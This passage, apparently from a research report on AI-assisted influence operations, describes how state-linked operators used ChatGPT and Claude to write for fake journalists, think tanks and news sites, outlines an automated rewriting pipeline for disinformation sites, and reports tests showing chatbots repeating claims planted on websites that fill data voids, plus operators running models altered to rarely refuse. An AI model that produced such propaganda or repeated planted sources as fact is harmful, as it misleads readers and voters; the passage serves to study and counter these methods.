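It is harder still to say how much of the material was false. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* calls the articles hoaxes. Mina is more careful and notes that an article can make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who commissioned it. *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation* (Stauffer, 2026) quotes a description of the personas as a way "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". Every article misled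 readers about its author, but that alone doesn't make its argument wrong.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company running campaigns for hire, but it could not identify the company or its client.

### How one column reached a Florida newspaper

David Adlerstein publishes the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. He received a column in which Hoskins warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran, and found it thoughtful and suitable for his readers. He did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years.

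Mina retells this from the Washington Post's investigation, and the column's route fits the three stages of laundering closely:

| Stage | What happened to the column | Whose reputation supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | It entered PeaceVoice's supply of articles under the name Ervin B. Hoskins | Hoskins's, which consisted of his profiles and earlier articles |
| Layering | PeaceVoice passed it to the Port St. Joe Star | PeaceVoice's, after years of supplying the paper |
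| Integration | The Star printed it for its readers in Florida | The newspaper's own |

Tull had to build a second website to cite his first, but the Iranian operators could use PeaceVoice, which the Star already trusted. Readers relied on the Star, which relied on PeaceVoice, which relied on a name. PeaceVoice said it had been unaware of the deception, and Mina stresses that the scheme depended on editors not knowing.

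Nothing suggests that PeaceVoice or the newspaper changed what the column said, so the case fits only the looser definition of laundering. Readers in Port St. Joe still had no way to tell that the column came from Iran.

One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website, where staff do not review posts before they appear. The total of almost 100 articles therefore includes some that no editor saw, and only those that an editor chose are evidence that the disguise fooled a professional.

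PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions. This may make the same method less convenient, but it does not address the main deception, which was that Hoskins did not exist. He would have been just as fictitious if a person had written his whole column. A real peace campaigner who uses ChatGPT to correct her English does not deceive anyone about who she is.

### A research centre that hired real researchers

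OpenAI's October report also covers Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India.

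The operators seem to have controlled the centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that they used her name to hire the centre's unwitting researchers, pay them and direct their work.

The centre published more than 60 articles. An accurate article about the Indian diaspora helps give the centre a record that holds up when sceptical readers check it, and staff who can vouch for it sincerely, even though the article does nothing obvious to harm Ukraine. The operators probably employed the staff for this reason, although they may also have wanted the research or the local contacts.

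ChatGPT seems to have had little to do with those articles. The operators used it mainly for their internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The serious exceptions were the fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, which ChatGPT helped to write. Some of this material circulated online. According to Antoniuk, at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

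In one scheme, the operators claimed in internal reports, they had emailed schools in May 2026 from a fake address in the name of the education authority in Lima, Peru. In the emails, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

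OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. If the schools did hold the events, the journalists who covered them had something true to report. The instruction behind the events was false, but a reporter who attended one would have had no particular reason to question it.

Most of the evidence for that condition comes from the operators, who wanted to impress a superior. OpenAI warned that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. For example, they claimed to be behind a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly took over influence operations from the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

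The claim might mean that Dark Clark belonged to Politology, or only that its operators were boasting about someone else's work. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, which fits either explanation, and OpenAI could not determine which was correct. Lautman adds that investigators from All Eyes on Wagner found that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, but they did not link these to Dark Clark.

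### An institute with borrowed scholars

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) identified it as the centre of an influence operation promoted by ChatGPT users who very likely worked from Russia. The institute's website, which dates from February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

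OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 of them, or 94%, came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited some to the wrong people. It attributed an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, to a specialist in South Asian politics at Nottingham. It credited an article from the Migration Policy Institute to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so whoever compiled the page may have confused the two names.

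A copied academic article may be accurate, and few readers would object to one on migration governance. The operation used such articles to make the rest of its website look respectable. The same site carried a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably and hostile reports on countries that had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine. One report compared France under Emmanuel Macron to an opened safe whose contents were now for sale. Klein had described racist claims gaining respectability from the material around them, but in this case the operation supplied both the claims and the respectable material.

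The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some posts came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, while others came from accounts that looked like ordinary users' but posted little except Burke Institute articles. ChatGPT also wrote replies to real people on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the country reports.

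Some of its work served a wider network. One operator used ChatGPT to write German-language posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen channels aimed at several countries and to summarise their activity in Russian. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign in its English that they were Russian, but OpenAI noticed apparent machine translation from a Slavic language on the institute's website.

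The case is easy to misreport. Jessica Brandt, a senior fellow at an American think tank, analysed it in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The summary above her article says ChatGPT helped build the institute, including its papers and index. Her own text describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute, which is much closer to OpenAI's findings. The operators could have used another company's model for the website, but OpenAI presents no evidence that they did.

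Brandt asked some of the scholars involved. The institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of them had heard of it. UNICEF, which the website named as a partner, denied any partnership. The institute replied to the press coverage with an unsigned statement that Brandt calls heated. The statement disputed the French newspaper Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial. The institute names no founder or leader, and its website was still publishing on 3 September.

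These facts make what the institute said about itself very hard to believe, but they don't show who created it. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the Russian users. They might have believed the institute was genuine, as the researchers in Latin America did, or helped to run it. OpenAI's most direct evidence about the Russian users concerns the promotion, because it could observe that part.

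According to Brandt, Meta found that the operators had also tried to plant fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. A reader who found one there might trust it because of the site's reputation, much as Adlerstein relied on PeaceVoice's.

### Official messages in other people's voices

An operator can use an institute's reputation without building a website or listing any scholars. The Iranian operators who had Claude disguise official messages did this by attributing false claims to RAND, Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all American research institutions. Anthropic groups the operators' three state-aligned accounts under the label GTG-34001.

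A false attribution of this kind takes almost no effort, because the words "according to RAND" lend a claim as much credibility as a website full of stolen articles. A suspicious reader can search RAND's publications for the claim, but failing to find it doesn't prove much, since the reader may have missed the right study. RAND can deny making the claim if it learns about it, but the denial may not reach the people who believed it.

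These claims also had both false content and a false source, whereas the Hoskins column needed only a false source. Mina discusses Iran-related cases from both OpenAI and Anthropic and finds no evidence that they belonged to a single operation, so the use of false identities in both is not evidence of a common author.

### Whether the AI or the false front does the work

A sceptic could say that AI was incidental to all of these operations. Editors and readers trusted a journalist, a research centre or a famous think tank, and propagandists were inventing such sources long before language models existed. The KGB ran Operation Denver and Jenna Abrams gained a Twitter following years before ChatGPT. OpenAI largely agrees about its own two October cases, writing that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier.

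When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said that AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024). Posing as a journalist, expert or research institute is one way to do that.

In Bogus Bylines, the same operators used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments. The articles, credited to a journalist and a publication, appeared in real outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The comments were credited to neither and attracted few likes, views or replies. ChatGPT could provide fluent English for both, so fluency alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is rough because articles and comments also differ in length and in where people read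 them.

The Burke Institute's promotional posts, the part of that operation that depended most on ChatGPT, also typically got few views. According to OpenAI's Bot Mutiny, among the 30 covert operations the company has exposed, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. However, more skilful or better-funded operators may be more likely to place material in real outlets, so the outlets may not explain all of the difference.

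A false front still needs something to publish and people to run it. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI believes AI helped the operators work more efficiently and at greater scale, write more fluently and edit better. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators produce language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Adlerstein printed the column partly because PeaceVoice had sent it and partly because he thought it was good.

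Operators in Iran could have hired a skilled English-speaking editor to do the same work. The editor would have cost more than a chatbot and taken longer to compare each draft with each publication's guidelines, and might eventually have talked to a reporter. The work doesn't seem to need the most powerful models, since none of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

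Without ChatGPT, the Burke Institute would have kept its website, its stolen articles and its index, and lost some posts that few people saw. Dark Clark would have kept its researchers and their 60 articles, but its operators would have needed another way to write their reports, forged documents and audio scripts. Bogus Bylines would have lost the most. It would still have had seven false names and a supply of drafts, but the drafts would probably have been in weaker English and less well suited to each editor. To estimate how many articles it would then have placed, researchers would need to know how many pitches editors rejected and how the same operators fared without a model.

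In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had used ChatGPT to generate long articles in Spanish that denigrated the United States. Mainstream news outlets in Latin America published them, sometimes under the name of a Chinese company. That byline gave readers a hint of the articles' origin, so the source was less well hidden than in Hoskins's case. The case suggests that a model can write articles that established outlets will publish, rather than only polish them, although a competent human propagandist could have written them too.

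The argument also separates the AI from the false front too sharply, because the models helped make parts of the front. ChatGPT wrote Harrison's biography and designed logos for Telegram channels, and Claude helped Iranian officials sound like foreigners. Even so, the evidence supports the sceptic's view that the apparent source was mostly what persuaded editors and readers. It also supports the reply about cost, since one program did work that would otherwise have required translators, editors and clerks.

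Using ChatGPT also hurt the operators themselves, because it exposed the Burke Institute. They had built the elaborate institution without OpenAI's models, but then asked ChatGPT to advertise it. OpenAI's investigation began with the AI-generated posts and only then led to the website, the copied articles and the misused names.

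## AI-written news sites and content farms

OpenAI could trace most of the Burke Institute's articles because the institute had copied them. Many operators of fake news sites avoid being traced this way by having a model reword real articles before publishing them. This suits propagandists, who need believable articles to surround an occasional false story, and businesses that want advertising money.

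### The production line

A website whose only article concerned clockwork ducks would not fool many people in Marrowby. If Tull wanted the *Courier* to pass for a newspaper, he would need football results, road closures and other news every day. He could automate most of the work:

1. A program collects new articles from real news sites, and a model may help to choose among them.
2. A model rewrites each article, with a political slant if the prompt asks for one.
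3. The program adds an invented reporter's name, sometimes with a generated photograph.
4. The program publishes the article at a set time.
5. Tull's other websites link to the article or cite it as a source.

Once this is running, he can add the duck story as one article among hundreds.

Rewriting is the easiest request to disguise because it resembles ordinary publishing work. The source article is real, and most of its facts are usually correct. Honest publishers reword agency reports every day, and a magazine with conservative or socialist readers may reasonably want a matching tone, so the user can leave the purpose unstated. The invented reporter and the false story come in at other steps, and the rewriting prompt may contain neither.

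### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news site. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to the Russia-linked campaign that Linvill and Warren described as narrative laundering. The site had helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

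Most of the site's articles were filler, which until September 2023 the operators copied almost word for word from other outlets, largely The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published the same day. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

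*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the same operation before and after the switch to AI. It covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and finds that the site published 2.4 times as many a day after the switch. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the effect.

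AI may have raised DCWeekly's output more by widening the supply of material than by saving labour. Copying an article takes almost no work, so rewriting one with a model can hardly take less. But a site that only copies needs sources that already have the right slant. With a model, DCWeekly could take stories from Fox News and make them more cynical about the US government, or translate Russian state media into English. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, probably to help select them. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation might have changed at the same time.

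The researchers have weaker evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics. They report that entropy, a measure of topic diversity, almost doubled, but it rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. They calculated entropy for each article and averaged the results, so it measures how much a typical article mixed topics. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. A second test, which used a classifier to compare June with October, is easier to interpret. It found more coverage of guns, crime and international news in October, and less of American domestic affairs. Coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

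To test persuasion, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and used them in a survey of 880 American adults. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the main argument. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

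This suggests that an early model could replace the work of partisan writers without an obvious loss, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of article persuade equally well, especially with only 20 examples. The survey sampled the site's ordinary war coverage, so it doesn't show whether AI would have made the yacht story more believable.

### Instructions left in published articles

More sites of this kind soon appeared, under names such as the *Miami Chronicle*, the *Boston Times* and the *London Crier*. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, linked twelve sites to DCWeekly and named the network CopyCop. By March 2024 the network had published over 19,000 articles, and each site seemed to upload new ones automatically every hour.

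Many of these articles seem to have been published without anyone reading them. More than 90 of them, on a site called *Great British Geopolitics*, still contained the operator's instructions for the model to rewrite the text from a conservative standpoint, against President Emmanuel Macron's liberal policies and in favour of working-class French people. The originals came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. Text left in another article described a longer list of preferences, which included portraying Republicans and Russia positively and Democrats and the war in Ukraine negatively.

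These mistakes give outsiders a rare view of a propagandist's prompts. The leaked instructions state the slant openly, without a fictional setting or a claim to be doing research, and they don't ask the model to invent facts. We can see only the prompts that leaked, which may not be typical of the network's, but they fit the idea that a request to rewrite text needs little disguise.

People seem to have written the invented stories themselves. One story, in the *London Crier*, claimed that Zelensky had bought King Charles's Highgrove House for £20 million, and one social media post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. In May 2024 the network registered 120 more sites within three days, and by early June it had over 1,000 author profiles. But Recorded Future found little or no sign that anyone was sharing its new AI-written articles on social media.

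### CopyCop's own models

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified at least 200 further sites, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election in February 2025. One group of sites posed as a fictional fact-checking organisation, Truefact, and published in languages including Swahili and Turkish. The company attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and says Russian military intelligence supports it. In 2024, Dougan said he owned the new sites The New York Times had reported on, but denied they were part of a Russian influence operation.

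By 2025, the network was very likely running open-weight models on its own servers. Dougan claimed this in an interview with French media, which showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. He had also said that he asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train a version of Meta's Llama. Recorded Future suggests that the network used two versions of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to rarely refuse requests. This is tentative because it relies partly on a training cutoff date that a model generated, and such dates are often wrong.

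Dougan complained publicly that Western models were biased and that none of the existing ones was very good at amplifying Russian news. His complaint was not that they refused requests.

Altering a model so that it stops refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles contained messages from the model asking the operator to clarify the request, and Recorded Future thinks the altered models make such mistakes more likely. But the network left similar text in its articles when it was using OpenAI's models, so a lack of proofreading could also explain the messages.

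Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, only six had carried the network's invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 published rewritten news. This gives each site a history that the operators can use later, much as ordinary posts did for the "Jenna Abrams" account.

The operators can also cite one of their sites as a source on another. In June 2025, a site imitating Armenia's Green Party accused the French company Orano of plotting with the US government to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It credited "French media reports" and linked to *Courrier France 24*, another CopyCop site. Tull did the same when he credited the duck story to "local media" on his second website.

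### Outlets that seem to confirm one another

The network that Anthropic traced to the advertising agency LKM Company worked on a similar scale. According to Anthropic, its roughly 70 fake newsrooms published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each newsroom had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the posts. The operators added politics to nonpolitical stories and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

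On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic took the timing as a sign of coordination, but a reader who found two of the articles might think that two newsrooms had reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, although the 318 articles about it make up less than 4% of the total. The accounts around the sites are better evidence of this focus, because in the first weeks most of the fake followers had ties to Congo, and the network's Congolese news page was its most shared account. The articles typically supported the Congolese government, so a customer with a stake in the conflict may have paid for them. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence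 that a government directed the work.

Established outlets can create the same impression. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-24015, the users of four accounts used Claude as an editorial desk for Russian state media. The former editor of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and through RIA Novosti, and a network of other Russian and Moldovan outlets amplified them. Anthropic calls the result a false verification loop, because a reader who checks the story finds it in several places and may assume each outlet confirmed it independently.

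A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and supplied content to a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. Another user, employed by a state-owned outlet, had Claude write captions and voice-over scripts from material from Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one item went on air. Anthropic does not know what share of these outlets' work was produced with Claude.

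The method, which didn't require anyone to invent a newsroom, resembles Carrasco Rodríguez's source magnification. Repetition can also affect readers who don't look for confirmation. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which repeating a claim makes people more likely to think it true. Older campaigns often posted the same message word for word, which made them easy to recognise, but a model can rephrase the message every time.

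### Farms that run on advertising

A content farm mass-produces cheap articles, usually to attract advertising. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counted 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026. The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month, fast enough to double again in six to ten months. To be counted, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written text without clearly disclosing it, and must look like the work of human journalists. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running list by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives the same total across 16 languages but also requires strong evidence that nobody properly oversees what a site publishes.

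Content farms often make money from programmatic advertising, in which software places advertisements on websites without regard to their quality. A company may therefore pay for space on a site it has never heard of. Since a rewritten article costs very little to produce, a farm can profit even when each visitor brings in little income.

In October 2025, a content farm called *News 24* reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The article carried advertisements from companies including Expedia, AT&T and YouTube. NewsGuard had previously found as many as 141 major brands advertising on such sites within two months. The farm earns the same whether or not readers believe the story, so it has little reason to care whether the story is true.

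NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers and benefits if they take the problem seriously, but its count may well be too low. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, Jordaan (2026) reports that Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. The two lists may use different criteria, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many sites NewsGuard missed.

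Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, an average of dozens each. They plagiarise or rewrite real journalism to get it into Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Manach first noticed the sites in 2024, when Google's alerts sent him to articles attributed to journalists who did not exist. The operators produce articles in much the same way as CopyCop, though apparently without its political aim.

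Propagandists can still use a farm's false stories. The site *CitizenWatchReport* claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media amplified the claim, which then spread to large social media accounts in the United States. NewsGuard's total also counts 358 sites that it links to Storm-1516, another name for CopyCop, so it includes both commercial farms and propaganda sites.

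### Local news with a political purpose

Political groups were imitating local newspapers well before they could use modern language models. Research by Columbia University's Tow Center (2022) followed Metric Media, a partisan network of more than 1,200 sites that claimed to fill the gap left by shrinking local newsrooms. Other groups buy advertisements through pages posing as news outlets, a tactic that depends more on money and a convincing name than on AI. Tharp (2026), in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, found that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money, and an affiliated group had spent over $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook advertisements that attacked Democrats through such pages.

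AI seems to be central to *The Wire by Acutus*, an anonymously run site that launched in December 2025. In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed the advocacy group Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concludes that Chen almost certainly does not exist. Model Republic ran the site's 94 articles through the AI detector Pangram, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

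The site's own code, which anyone could read in a browser, is stronger evidence. It contained a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. It also exposed records of an automated review. In a typical case, someone dealt with all the problems the review raised within 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. The review's overall verdict on 42 of the articles was that they still needed revision.

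Acutus therefore seems to have produced its articles differently. Its software could gather answers from real people and build an article around them, which other publishers were free to reprint. The articles had no bylines, so the invented reporter was meant to deceive the people he interviewed rather than the readers.

Model Republic also alleges that a super PAC it associates with OpenAI appears to fund the site, which has published attacks on critics of the AI industry. It reports links to Targeted Victory, which it places at the centre of a $125 million political operation by OpenAI. The detector results and drafting tools show how the articles were made but not who paid for them, so the funding claim remains an allegation.

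### Chatbots that repeat planted sites

A fake news site can now reach people who never visit it. When someone asks a chatbot about current events, software may search the web and add the text it finds to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on that text. The site's operator does not need to assign the model a role, invent a cover story or even have an account with the chatbot. The user is asking an honest question, so nothing in the request calls for a refusal, and the model receives the planted article as source material.

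The method works best on subjects that reliable outlets have not covered, known as data voids. If no real newspaper reports on Marrowby's council, a chatbot asked about the ducks may find only the *Courier* and Tull's second website.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of this weakness in Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The researchers built their questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream outlets hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

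One question asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, which the researchers say had not happened. Mistral answered it eight times. Some answers found no evidence for the claim, while others presented it as settled fact. The table converts the overall results into approximate shares of all 128 answers:

| What the model did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
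|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but questioned or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The 70% figure is therefore not an error rate, because it includes Claude's answer about Volnoye, which attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said Claude could find no independent confirmation. That answer was about as good as the available evidence allowed. The last row of the table is a better guide to how often the models misled people, and it shows a clear difference between the models.

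The choice of questions also limits what the test can show. The researchers deliberately picked subjects on which the models would find few reliable sources, and their question about Volnoye put the Russian claim directly to the model. This is a sensible way to look for a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. The researchers also repeated questions, so the 128 answers cover fewer than 128 separate claims. Some of those claims were contested rather than known to be false, because a lack of coverage makes claims hard for researchers to check too.

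Other tests had lower figures or more reassuring results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, developed with NewsGuard researchers. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", although some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. NewsGuard had already identified these narratives as false, so the chatbots may have been able to find corrections. An earlier audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The tests used different models and questions, so they don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

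The Global Disinformation Index also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. The sites had turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers, and the block reduced this to one. The block did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims, although 34 answers are too few to be sure. This may be because other sites had already repeated the claims. If so, blocking the original source would not stop a claim that has already been laundered.

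American campaigns can benefit from data voids too, because few outlets cover an individual congressional race in detail. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin in important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The contrast suggests that companies can reduce the problem by choosing sources more carefully.

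According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test answers, about half of the total. One of the sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 articles, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Beacon*. This could have happened even if all 16 articles were accurate and written by people. Because someone had set up a website to write about McCann's plan, it may in fact have been the most detailed one online.

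## How far the content spreads and whether it persuades

An operator can get a false story onto a website, into a newspaper or into a chatbot's answer and still achieve nothing. People have to see the story, some of them have to believe it, and a few may then act differently as a result. In Marrowby, a resident could read about the clockwork ducks, believe that the council voted for them, and vote against a councillor at the next election.

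How widely content spreads is weak evidence of how well it persuades, and vice versa. A video with 100,000 views may have convinced nobody, and an article that convinced readers in an experiment may be one that nobody else would have opened.

### The Breakout Scale

AI companies usually report reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Breakout happens when content spreads beyond the operation's own accounts or the community where the operation planted it. Nimmo wanted investigators to compare operations quickly using publicly observable evidence, without waiting for proof that anyone's opinion had changed.

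| Category | What has happened to the content | Operation reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform, in the community where it started | The China-linked tariff campaign |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without catching on, or reaches new communities on one platform | The Malaysian platform |
| Three | Real communities on several platforms pick it up | The Burke Institute (lower end) |
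| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream outlets carry it | Bogus Bylines |
| Five | A celebrity or another person with a large following amplifies it | Dark Clark |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | None of these five |

The tariff campaign's operators sought a global audience. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), they asked for content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese as well as English, but most of the posts that OpenAI found on X drew little or no visible reaction. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform only one category higher. The platform's dashboards showed millions of views, but views that an operator manufactures don't count as breakout.

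The Burke Institute's posts got few views, but OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Some of those followers may be fake, and one person can follow several channels, so the sum of the follower counts isn't a reliable measure of the audience.

Low ratings are normal. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In a later case, STORM-2035, fake accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military power. OpenAI found that their typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

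### Why two operations scored higher

On the day OpenAI announced the cases, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* that the company had given Bogus Bylines a Four and Dark Clark a Five.

The rating of Four is easy to justify, because real publications carried the Iranian operation's articles. But the outlets were small or medium-sized, and the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. Almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 comes to fewer than seven a month, which one busy freelancer could write. A caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes propaganda "on a mass scale", which seems to overstate that output.

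Dark Clark's rating is based on fact-checks and official denials that seem to respond to its fakes. In March 2026, the outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also circulated fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

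A government is unlikely to deny a rumour it thinks nobody has heard, so its denial is reasonable evidence of reach. The denial fits Nimmo's definition of Category Five less well, because a celebrity who shares a false story lends it support, while a ministry that denies one brings it to a large audience with a correction attached. The Category Five rating is therefore evidence that Dark Clark's claims became hard to ignore, but it doesn't measure how many Bolivians believed their taps would run dry.

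### When the signs of reach are fake

Operators can fabricate the evidence a rating depends on. When OpenAI first reported on the Russian operation Stop News in October 2024, it rated the operation Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws in the websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category Two.

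The material had appeared on the British sites, but nobody there had chosen to publish it. Tull could do the same by adding a page to the website of Marrowby's library without permission and then listing the library as a partner. An investigator who counted the websites would mistake unauthorized posting for breakout.

The categories also don't measure audience size. Stop News had a YouTube channel with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100 per video. A related TikTok channel had one video with 63,300 views and another with 87. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts received more than four retweets. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos further or that news outlets had cited them, so the views did not raise the rating. Some of the Iranian columns may well have had fewer readers than the most popular video had viewers,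 but a column in a real newspaper is rated two categories higher.

Raw numbers deserve less weight because operators can inflate them. In one exchange on X that OpenAI published from the Chinese operation Nine–emdash Line, every reaction to the original posts came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated that operation a Two. To account for inflated numbers, people using the scale look for real people and institutions that pass the content on, but Stop News succeeded for a while by faking this.

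Timing affects the ratings too. Companies normally rate an operation when they report having stopped it, so a campaign rated Two may have been weak, or investigators may have caught it early.

### Eight per cent of the conversation

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who direct Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, measure reach more directly. With colleagues, they followed 11 invented stories that Storm-1516, a Russia-linked campaign, planted over about a year and a half about President Zelensky's supposed extravagance. They explained their approach in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

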